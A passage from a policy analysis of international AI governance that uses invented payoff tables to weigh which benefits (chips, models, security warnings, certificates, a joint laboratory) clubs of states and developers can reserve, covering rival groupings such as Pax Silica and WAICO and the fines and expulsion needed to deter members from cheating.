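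A five-month lead may still be very valuable, because a government that gets a strong hacking model early can use it to repair its own systems before criminals can download something similar. But members have to renew this advantage with each new model, whereas an outsider's lack of chips persists. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen again if open-weight models become dangerous enough for security agencies to stop their release.

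Some of what members tried to reserve may also leak through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models. The agencies call this the core of the companies' development strategy and conclude that it made their models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

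Sources disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, members could widen the gap by guarding access better, but if the other two are right, doing so would mainly inconvenience customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct copying. Adding members would also give outsiders more accounts to copy from.

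The supply of free models depends partly on China too. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including controls on deploying restricted models overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. It therefore leaves outsiders their main substitute for now, but it would let the Chinese government restrict later models. China could then make access conditional as well. Martindale reports that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

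Sharing models or chips can make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work in which help from the leader brings a laggard close enough to think it could win. Sharing money avoids much of this problem, because a fund that pays members a share of AI profits gives them no new technical ability. The payments can also stop if a member breaks the rules. However, additional recipients add nothing to the fund. A fund of 100 pays ten members 10 each, and an eleventh member reduces this to about 9.1. Recipients would also need to trust the leading states to keep paying. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around promised benefits could be more vulnerable if the leaders withdrew them.

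### Safety and security knowledge

Outsiders can learn much safety knowledge, such as a better way to test a model, without harm to members, and every developer that uses it makes accidents less likely. Dennis and colleagues compare this to space, where the United States shares data on satellite positions with China because a collision would hurt both. Knowledge of an exploitable weakness is different because outsiders could use it to do harm.

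On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed the discovery.

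A government that hears early can switch its most sensitive systems before others know there is a problem, but it is hard to do this quietly. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency publicly urged the most sensitive American networks to move faster to the newer standards. Any foreign government could follow the same advice without knowing what was wrong with the old standards. So once members act on an early warning, others can protect themselves too, and the advantage left to members is mostly the ability to attack.

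Members also have reason to want outsiders to repair their own systems. A bank in a member country exchanges data with banks elsewhere, and an attacker can steal that data from either end. Each country that repairs its systems makes the others a little safer, whether or not it has signed the agreement.

Members also cannot count on staying ahead. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and others could do the same. If four other laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance per month of making the same discovery, the chance that at least one makes it within six months is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92 per cent. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December 2026 that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

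The companies chose to tell the American government about the cryptographic weaknesses first, and it then chose to brief Britain. No treaty governed these decisions. An agreement could instead entitle members to a warning within, say, a week. This would appeal to a state without its own frontier laboratories, and other members could advise it on repairs without revealing the method of attack. The United States would be harder to persuade, since it already hears first and each additional government informed is another possible source of leaks.

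### Certificates

Certificates look like the best club good of the five, since they are easy to withhold from non-members and give the holder no dangerous ability. Trager and colleagues proposed such an agreement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Members would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if AI had played a part in making the goods, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

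This ban would be difficult to enforce. Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a shirt whether an AI system designed it or planned its delivery. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up a similar ban on electronics made with CFCs. Restricting AI services themselves would be easier, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot or a medical system comes from a certified country, and customers will usually know which one they are using.

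A second problem is that nobody can yet certify that an advanced model is safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot provide confident assurances of safety. Results can change with small differences in a test's wording, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. That is a reason to certify jurisdictions rather than models, as Trager and colleagues proposed. An inspector can find out whether a country has a competent regulator that examines models before release, even if the regulator's tests are imperfect. Such a certificate gives buyers weaker assurance than certifying the model itself would, and they should not treat it as a guarantee of safety.

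Countries also regulate different things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Seventeen define which general-purpose models their rules cover. Fifteen of these do so by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. A model could therefore need a certificate in South Korea but fall outside the rules elsewhere.

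Twenty jurisdictions would need 190 separate negotiations to recognise one another's rules pair by pair. If they all adopted a common standard, each would only have to compare its rules with that standard. The first few countries to agree on one would therefore have considerable influence, because later members would find it easier to adopt the existing standard than to negotiate a new one.

The size of the market still matters most. Chatham House, a London research institute, observes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, but that few governments have copied the EU's AI law. Companies evidently care about European customers. Their governments may not feel the same pressure, because a developer can meet European requirements without any change in its home country's laws.

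### A joint laboratory

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money to reach the frontier alone, build advanced models together. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so each country that joins reduces what the others pay. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them might return home to work at a joint laboratory.

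One set of projections puts the cost of a leading training run at $6.6 billion by 2028 and the computers for it at $20.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion and $3 billion in 2025. The total rises from $3.5 billion to $27.2 billion. A country that could just afford the project alone in 2025 would need seven equal partners three years later to keep its share of the cost at the same level. The critical mass of members therefore grows the longer countries wait. These projections are rough and leave out the failed experiments and repeated training runs that a developer needs to stay at the frontier.

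In October 2025 the United States had nearly 14 times as much AI computing power as the other members of the G7 combined. The European Union plans to have five large facilities by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. These would help a lot, but most of the chips would be American. A joint laboratory meant to reduce dependence on the United States would therefore rely on American chips, its most important input, at least until Europe could make its own.

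Belfield's proposed project with American allies avoids that conflict because the United States would lead it. Other projects would eventually merge into it, which could reduce the number of frontier developers. The bridge powers' laboratory would add a developer. Abecassis and colleagues hope the laboratory would compete by building more trustworthy systems, but a new rival might also make existing developers hurry. The effect on risk depends on which response is stronger, and there is no direct evidence on that yet.

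The laboratory could reserve its models for members through licences. Members can already buy a closed model or download an open one, so they would pay mainly for an assurance that nobody could cut them off. A hospital system or an army may value that assurance highly, but most businesses would probably choose whichever model was better. Abecassis and colleagues add that a group with varied interests would find it harder to withhold a model from everyone else, which would benefit outsiders but give them less reason to contribute.

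### What companies may agree among themselves

Unlike states, AI companies are subject to American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a security flaw is fairly safe because it has little effect on prices or output. A joint promise to stop training large models is much riskier because courts have generally condemned plain agreements to limit output, regardless of motive.

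Keeping a competitor out can be illegal too. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency whose by-laws let members block rival newspapers from joining and barred members from passing its news to outsiders. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court was more lenient towards a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, reserving the harshest treatment for groups that have market power or control something competitors need.

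The more a developer needs what a club of AI companies reserves for its members, the stronger its incentive to join, but also the stronger its legal case if the club turns it away. The club can reduce this legal risk by admitting any developer that meets published safety standards, because it would then be excluding companies for failing to meet the standards rather than for being competitors.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November,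 most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The experts' position seems sensible for incident reports and joint testing, where companies mostly need to know what they may discuss, but it would not be enough for a joint pause. Antitrust is also not the only obstacle to cooperation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. This was a modest step, since each could already use the other's models, but they did not complete it.

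Governments can avoid the problem by making safety measures compulsory, because a company that obeys such a rule has not conspired with anyone. In October 2026, for example, an American task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The strongest forms of exclusion, such as refusing chips to uncertified developers, will therefore probably have to come from governments.

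### Three states decide

The same agreement can look very different to a leading state, a close follower and a state without frontier developers. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each entry in the first five rows is the difference between having the resource as a member and being refused it as an outsider, assuming the other two states join.

| | Leader | Close follower | State without frontier developers |
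|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Models | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Certificates | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint laboratory | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of inspections and limits | −8 | −9 | −2 |
| Gain from reserved benefits | −5 | 2 | 8 |
| Restraint by its main rival | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total gain from joining | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The leader already has the chips and models, so the reserved benefits are worth less to it than what it gives up by joining. It joins only because its rival will then accept limits too, and it must think this more than about 71 per cent likely (5 divided by 7). Better inspection might change its decision, but better access to shared resources would hardly affect it.

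For the follower, chips are the largest benefit. China, the obvious example, is already cut off from the most advanced ones. A conditional agreement would therefore offer it something new, as Belfield notes in reply to the charge that his plan is hostile to China. But the follower has to believe the chips will arrive. If it expects no restraint from the leader, it joins only if it thinks delivery is more than two-thirds likely. If domestic chips halve the value of imports from 6 to 3, it stays out even when delivery is certain, because it would gain 8 from the reserved benefits and lose 9 by joining.

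The third state gains the most by joining rather than staying out, but 6 of its 10 points come from avoiding a loss that the agreement itself would impose, since it can currently buy both chips and models. Compared with having no agreement, it gains only 2. If inspections and limits cost it 5 instead of 2, it would face entrapment, because it would still gain 5 by joining but would be worse off by 1 than if the agreement had never existed. Belfield expects resentment from large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in this example that resentment would seem justified.

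Such states might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a vote on the rules or a guaranteed supply. Dennis and colleagues warn against conditions that make these states more dependent, such as having to use only the provider's cloud computing services. Members also need these states to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

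### Whether the leaders gain enough

Chatham House doubts that the leading states would join. It argues that the United States has no reason to bind its AI companies by treaty, because it can regulate them itself at any time. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training methods. Without these two countries, an agreement would lack most of the world's computing power and most of the frontier developers.

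American behaviour in 2026 gives this argument some support. The US government reviewed new models before Britain did and heard about the cryptographic weaknesses first, without giving up anything in a treaty. It also has partners for the narrower task of controlling supply. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* describes a nine-government effort in November to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. A country that can get so much of what it wants this way has little need for shared testing or certificates.

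The main reply is that regulation at home does not restrain anyone abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A longer pause would require China to stop as well. This reply applies only to a government that wants to pause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist.

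China's objection does not apply to every form of verification. Belfield describes checks that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing, and inspections that examine randomly chosen chips only for tampering. Neither requires access to a model's weights. These methods might be enough for an agreement about computing power, but they would not be enough for Scher and colleagues' draft, which also restricts research and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers. China might still consider an agreement about computing power even if it rejected one like Scher and colleagues' draft.

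Attitudes can also change. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe how the two governments began a dialogue on AI around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Talks commit governments to little, and Chatham House thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse for governments than coordinating. If so, it would help to have the technical arrangements ready beforehand, since inspectors and monitored data centres take years to organise.

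A leader that waits loses bargaining power even if no crisis comes. Its chips are worth less to a follower each year that the follower makes better ones of its own, and the advantage of early access to models has already shrunk. The leader may think it can wait if it expects to stay far ahead, but if it doubts that, it would get more for its chips now, while the follower still needs them.

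## Rival groups and recognition between them

A developer has so far had two choices, to join a group or to stay out. If there is a second group, the outside payoff becomes whatever the developer could get from its best alternative, which may be membership of that second group. With *a* others in one group, *b* in the other and the same cost c for both, it joins the first when

V(a) − c > the larger of U and V(b) − c

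where U is its payoff outside both groups.

Competition between groups can help an actor that has not yet joined one. Suppose nine of the ten developers in the running example have formed groups of five and four. Joining either group costs 4, and each other member still adds 1. The tenth developer would gain a net 1 in the group of five and 0 in the group of four. But its entry is worth 1 to every existing member, so the group of four would pay up to 4 to attract it. The group of five then has to pay it 3 to match that offer, and the developer ends up with 4 instead of 1.

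Developers that have already joined lose from the split. If seven form one group and three form another, and neither accepts the other's tests, each of the seven gets 6 − 4 = 2 and each of the three gets 2 − 4 = −2. Under full mutual recognition, every developer has nine partners and gets 9 − 4 = 5. Each member of the larger group gains 3 and each member of the smaller group gains 7, so both groups gain 21 in total.

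The three would do better to disband and get 0 each, unless being outside both groups has become worse than −2. That can happen if the seven cut off supplies that the three can replace only by working together.

### Why the larger network resists

Everyone gains from recognition in this example, but a group might still refuse it. Katz and Shapiro studied a similar decision, in which firms choose whether to make their products compatible so that each firm's customers benefit from the other's. They found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare, while those with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, even in some cases where it lowers total welfare.

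In their model, the price a firm receives is the most anyone would pay for a product with no other users, plus the value of the firm's network, minus the total sales of all firms. In an invented example with two firms, the most anyone would pay for a product with no other users is 8, and production costs nothing, so profit is price times sales. A network of 2 users adds 3 to the price, one of 7 adds 8, and one of 12 adds 10. If the products are incompatible and buyers expect one firm to dominate, that firm sells 7 units at 8 + 8 − 9 = 7, while its rival sells 2 units at 8 + 3 − 9 = 2. If the products are compatible, all the buyers form one network of 12, and each firm sells 6 units at 8 + 10 − 12 = 6.

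| | Large firm's profit | Small firm's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible products | 49 | 4 | 40.5 | 93.5 |
| Compatible products | 36 | 36 | 72 | 144 |

Compatibility raises total welfare by 50.5, but the large firm loses 13 because its rival's product is now just as useful as its own. The small firm gains 32, so it may favor compatibility even when society would be better off without it. If redesigning the products costs 60 and the small firm pays 20 of that, it still gains 12, while society as a whole loses 9.5.

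The two firms might also reject a worthwhile change if they decided together, because they would ignore buyers' gains. Their combined profits would rise by only 19, so they would not spend 30 on a redesign worth 50.5 to society. Katz and Shapiro find the same bias in their model generally.

Some of Katz and Shapiro's model applies to states. Governments, like buyers, care how large a group will become, and a group whose developers sell in the same markets as outsiders has something to lose by accepting outsiders' certificates. Other assumptions fit badly. Buyers in the model choose one brand, whereas a state can belong to several groups. Buyers also treat two networks of equal size as perfect substitutes, but a group that includes the makers of advanced chips is not equivalent to one of the same size that doesn't. Katz and Shapiro mostly treat the cost of compatibility as a fixed sum, while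 a state that recognises foreign certificates takes on a continuing risk that a foreign regulator will miss a dangerous flaw.

The biggest difference is that a firm decides whether its products are compatible but much of the benefit goes to its customers, whereas the members of an AI agreement both make the decision and get the benefit. This is why each of the seven developers would gain 3. If they still refuse, they must have another reason, such as commercial or military rivalry or the hope of better terms.

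Suppose the seven think the three will eventually give in and join under the larger group's rules. Those rules suit the seven, so each would get 6 instead of the 5 it would get with recognition. The three would have to redesign their systems, which would raise the cost to each from 4 to 6 and leave each with 3. Refusing recognition gives each of the seven 6 if the three give in and 2 if they don't, so refusing is worthwhile only if the chance that they give in is above 75 per cent.

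The larger group may yield first. If the payoffs are annual, each of the seven loses 3 by holding out for a year instead of giving in. If the three then relent, each of the seven gains an extra 1 a year and recovers the loss in three years. Each of the three loses 5 by holding out for a year, but gains an extra 2 a year if the seven then relent, and recovers the loss in two and a half years. Each side could reasonably expect the other to back down, so the split could last a long time even though both would gain by ending it.

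### The groupings in late 2026

The main American-led grouping is Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began with a declaration in December 2025 and, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after a summit in June 2026. Its stated aims are to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to protect the materials and technologies AI relies on. Tribune India's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* quotes the American government describing it as "a positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others".

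Pax Silica requires little of its members. Bean reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but defends it as a useful grouping. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the United States was offering trusted partners access to its AI technology and had not yet attached licensing requirements. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told IANS (*AI security*, 2026) that the partnership was flexible and "a two-way street". He also cited practical projects, including $50 million for a logistics platform in Panama.

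The United States and nine partners have also signed the San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) raises questions about how governments will finance and monitor the declaration's commitments, which include a proposed $250 million fund.

China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Most were in Asia or Africa, but Russia, Brazil and Serbia also signed. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operating.

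China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and 30 countries the use of an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. It made these promises to developing countries in general rather than to WAICO members, so a country might get the training without joining.

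WAICO also appears to ask little of its members. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, 孙 and 周 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. They list WAICO's three main tasks as helping countries build AI skills, matching those that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations' role in governing AI.

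Observers disagree about whether WAICO is a rival to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as an attempt to shape global technology governance outside the UN system. China says it is committed to governance under the UN, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance suggests that he did not regard WAICO as a rival, though he may have attended in order to influence it.

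The UN's efforts have been open to nearly every state from the start. The General Assembly's Global Digital Compact of 2024 led to a scientific panel on AI and talks about the UN's role. Wide membership gives these efforts legitimacy, but the UN has no chips or models to withhold from a state that ignores them.

A fourth approach is a coalition of democracies. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, describes one that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026. Members would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips and chipmaking technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access to them. Amodei warns that AI may change international security even more than nuclear weapons did. He also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models after independent tests, so this coalition could require much more of its members than Pax Silica does.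 He treats universal participation as a longer-term hope, but Ryan replies that risks with global consequences require governance that covers the whole world.

Testing or certifying AI models is not a main purpose of either Pax Silica or WAICO, so they have few certificates to recognise yet. Both reassure members that they will not face heavy regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a June declaration committing them to favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, while WAICO promises no unnecessary limits. For now the groups compete more over investment and influence than over safety standards.

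### States between the groups

When groups require so little, a state can easily belong to more than one. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) and the WAICO agreement in July 2026 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

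Kazakhstan also works with both sides. At the June Pax Silica summit, the American government announced plans for a joint economic zone in Kazakhstan to secure mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. Like the tenth developer, it can get offers from two groups, but it does not have to choose between them.

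A state with the right skills might go further and connect the groups. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", middle powers with technical ability and room to manoeuvre between the United States and China. Tran argues that even someone with full access to an AI model may be unable to trace why it produced a particular answer. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and records of how developers work, much as medicines regulators approve drugs after trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work. This gives influence to whoever runs trusted audits, and two great powers that cannot check each other's claims may accept a third country's assessment.

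Tran identifies three strategies. A state can delay and hedge, because it does not yet know which technology or rules will prevail and an early commitment may be hard to reverse. It can align selectively, siding with one power on some matters but not others. Or it can act as an intermediary between different sets of rules, for example by running certification that both sides trust.

In the running example, suppose one of the seven developers also joins the group of three and pays the full cost of 4 again.

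| Situation | Each of the other six | The broker | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Broker belongs to both groups | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both groups accept the broker's certificates | 5 | 1 plus fees | 5 |
| The groups recognise each other directly | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Belonging to both groups leaves the broker 1 worse off, because it pays another 4 for three more partners worth 3 in total. But once both groups accept its certificates, the other nine developers gain 36 between them, and the broker can charge for the service. If its fees exceed 4, it does better than it would if the groups recognised each other directly, so it may prefer that they stay divided even though it helps to connect them.

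The three countries in Tran's study are not equally well placed to act as intermediaries, and none is neutral. All three belong to Pax Silica. South Korea and Singapore also belong to the international network of testing institutes, but India does not. The Carnegie Endowment describes American concern about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, as well as India's wish to develop its own. India's technological ties to China might make it more acceptable to China as an intermediary, but they also give the United States a reason to distrust it.

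A broker also has to be able to run the models it certifies, even if Tran is right that nobody can fully explain how they work. The American government's intervention in 2026 delayed Britain's tests of new models, even though Britain is a close ally with a respected institute. A Singaporean institute could face the same problem with American models, and perhaps a worse one with Chinese models.

### When exclusion creates a rival

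Outsiders may respond to exclusion by joining the group on its terms, staying alone, or building a group of their own. If exclusion does them no harm beyond the benefits they miss, a developer outside every group gets a payoff of 0. Each member of a new group of n excluded developers gets (n − 1) − 4, which is positive only if there are at least six members, so three excluded developers would not form a group.

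Exclusion that does active harm makes a rival group much more likely. Suppose being excluded deprives each developer of supplies worth 3, and a rival group could replace them all. Three excluded developers would then form a group, because each would end up with −2 instead of −3. If the group could replace only half of the lost supplies, it would need four developers.

If they were allowed in, the three would still rather join the seven at any cost below 11, because they would get 9 minus that cost, which is more than the −2 they get in their own group. In this example, harsh exclusion creates a rival mainly when the outsiders have no way to join. Any state can join a group that requires only that its regulator pass an inspection, but China could not join a coalition of democracies without changing its political system, however carefully it regulates AI.

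China is also large enough to count as many of the developers in this example. Chinese companies already run models on chips made in China, and during the ozone negotiations China and India could have formed their own trading bloc. This makes a rival group more likely than if the same measures fell on several small countries.

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, months before the first Pax Silica declaration, so the dates do not support explaining it simply as a response to exclusion from that group. Earlier American chip controls may have contributed, as may China's absence from the network of testing institutes. But WAICO's planned work is mostly training and technical cooperation for developing countries, which does little to replace the most advanced chips. China's wish for influence among those countries explains WAICO's form at least as well as exclusion does.

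Supporters of a closed coalition can reply that trusted partners share more. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, agree that like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply, while broader groups have less common ground. Suppose five of the ten developers form a closed group. Each would need to get more than 2.25 from each partner, instead of 1, to beat the 5 it would get from recognition among all ten. Gains that large are plausible from sharing secrets about security weaknesses, but much less so from sharing ordinary incident reports.

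Ryan objects that a coalition cannot inspect the countries it most needs to inspect. Verification requires access wherever the risks arise, including in countries the members distrust, and countries are more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. Ryan accepts that verification between rivals is hard, and recalls that in 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons. Ryan sees this as a reason to start designing inspections early. But it also gives some support to the case for a coalition, since allies can begin cooperating before there are inspections that rivals would accept.

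### One body or several

Kerry and colleagues report that Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have all called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate advanced AI. A single body could set one standard and keep one archive of incidents, and no state would have to choose between rival groups.

Kerry and colleagues think this would be premature. They prefer several bodies with different memberships, because AI changes quickly and no single institution will have all the expertise it needs. Several bodies can try different approaches, and if one fails, others can carry on. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. Loosely connected organisations of engineers, companies and governments maintain its technical standards. They admit that the internet is also a warning, because it spread harmful material and engineers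 had to add security later.

The case for several bodies depends on the links between them. Kerry and colleagues appeal to the rule that a network's value grows with the square of its connections, but that rule is a reason not to divide a network. Ten developers in one group have 45 possible pairs. If they split into groups of seven and three, only 24 pairs remain, 21 in the larger group and 3 in the smaller. If the groups recognise each other, they regain the 21 pairs that link a developer in one group to a developer in the other.

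The argument about failure also depends on whether the bodies can do each other's work. If each of two bodies has an independent 20 per cent chance of deadlock in a given year, the chance that both are deadlocked is 4 per cent. But if one body trains officials and the other secures chip supplies, neither can take over when the other stops.

Mutual recognition between rival groups creates a risk that developers will look for the easiest test. Suppose one group's test catches 60 per cent of dangerous flaws and the other's catches 30 per cent at a lower price. If each group fully recognises the other's certificates, developers have a reason to take the cheaper test and sell everywhere, so protection in the stricter group's markets could fall by half. The stricter group could avoid this by accepting only certificates that meet a minimum standard and suspending recognition if the other group's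 testing got worse. A central body could set a single strict test for everyone, but any flaw that test missed would then be missed in every market.

This suggests a common minimum standard for certificates, above which several bodies could test in their own ways. Ryan's similar proposal would give the power to certify the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition, with the UN working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

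The number of institutions matters less where the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, disagree. Kerry and colleagues write that no broader consensus on limiting military AI is possible unless the two countries agree first. A common standard for testing advanced models would probably face the same obstacle, since a certificate that either country refused to recognize would be worth little to developers who want to sell there.

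## Joining compared with following the rules

A developer that does not intend to follow a club's rules may still want the club's certificate. Chips, early warnings and access to foreign markets are worth as much to a secret cheat as to an honest member, so making membership more attractive draws in both.

In August 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum published the model that gave the earlier figure of 36 per cent coverage. It works out when a developer would both join and comply. The author assumed all the inputs, so the results are only illustrative, but the algebra is correct. Membership is worth V, and following the rules costs C. A cheat avoids C and makes an extra gain G, but has to spend H on hiding what it does. Inspectors fine a cheat with probability p, and wrongly fine an honest member with probability w. The fine F can stand for any equivalent loss, such as the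 loss of a licence. The three payoffs are:

- honest membership: V − C − wF
- secret cheating: V + G − H − pF
- staying out: 0

Honest membership beats staying out if V − C − wF is above 0, which puts an upper limit on the fine:

F < (V − C) / w

Honest membership beats cheating if (p − w)F is greater than G + C − H, which puts a lower limit on it:

F > (G + C − H) / (p − w)

The post sets V at 0.48, C at 0.20, G at 0.35, H at 0.10, p at 0.50 and w at 0.06. The lower limit is then 0.45/0.44 = 1.023 and the upper limit is 0.28/0.06 = 4.667. The table shows one fine below the lower limit, one between the two limits and one above the upper limit.

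| Fine | Honest membership | Secret cheating | Staying out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.236 | 0.365 | 0 | Join and cheat |
| 1.46 | 0.192 | 0 | 0 | Join and follow the rules |
| 5.00 | −0.020 | −1.770 | 0 | Stay out |

The value of membership, V, affects the upper limit but not the lower one. A developer that cheats still receives V, so raising V makes developers more willing to join but no more willing to comply.

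Membership becomes more valuable as coverage rises, so at the post's chosen fine of 1.46, an honest developer joins once coverage passes the 36 per cent given earlier. A developer that planned to cheat would wait until coverage reached 60 per cent.

Halving the fine to 0.73 reverses that order. A developer that plans to cheat now gains by joining once coverage passes 14 per cent, while one that would never cheat gains only once it passes 30 per cent. A club with weak penalties may therefore attract cheats first. Suppose members hold 60 per cent of frontier capacity, but cheats control half of that. If only honest members' capacity makes membership more valuable, V falls from 0.48 to 0.24, just below an honest member's expected costs of 0.244.

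No fine can satisfy both conditions if inspectors punish honest members too often. The upper limit on the fine exceeds the lower limit only when w/p is below (V − C)/(V + G − H), which is 38 per cent here. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, they must wrongly fine fewer than about 19 per cent of honest members. That could be difficult with rules about how a model behaves, because the tests are unreliable, but should be much easier with a limit on the number of chips in a data centre.

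### What the forum model leaves out

The post fixes the payoff from staying out at 0, but members may make outsiders worse off. That would give developers a stronger reason to join, but no stronger reason to comply. If outsiders get −0.1, the upper limit on the fine rises to 0.38/0.06 = 6.333, while the lower limit stays at 1.023 because it depends only on the payoffs to honest and cheating members.

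Making it worse to stay out can even bring in more cheats. Suppose following the rules would cost one developer 0.60 instead of 0.20. At a fine of 1.46, it would get −0.208 as an honest member and 0 as a cheat. If staying out is also worth 0, it has no reason to join, but if staying out is worth −0.1, it joins and cheats. Barrett sees the same danger in climate treaties. He argues that trade restrictions have to apply to members that break the rules as well as to non-members, because otherwise a country could join to escape the restrictions without cutting its emissions.

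The gain from cheating may also grow as the club does. A developer that secretly trains a forbidden model gets further ahead if all its rivals are holding back. The post keeps this gain, G, at 0.35 whatever the coverage. At a fine of 1.46, cheating becomes the better choice once G exceeds 0.542, so a fine that deters cheating in a small club could stop doing so as the club grows.

The model also assumes that someone can collect the fine. A regulator can fine a company, but no one can force the United States or China to pay a fine.

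### Expulsion and other penalties

Expulsion needs no outside authority, since members only have to stop sharing. But it takes away no more than the value of membership, which is 0.48 at 60 per cent coverage and 0.80 at full coverage. Both fall short of the 1.023 needed to deter cheating. At full coverage, expulsion would be enough if inspectors caught more than 62 per cent of cheats instead of half. At 60 per cent coverage, they would have to catch nearly all of them. The detection rates needed in practice would be higher, because a cheat caught late has already had some of the benefits.

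Expelling a large member could also destroy the club. If a club covering 60 per cent of the world's frontier capacity expelled a developer with 25 per cent, its coverage would drop to 35 per cent, just below the level at which honest membership is worthwhile. The developer could therefore reasonably expect the other members to forgive it for breaking the rules.

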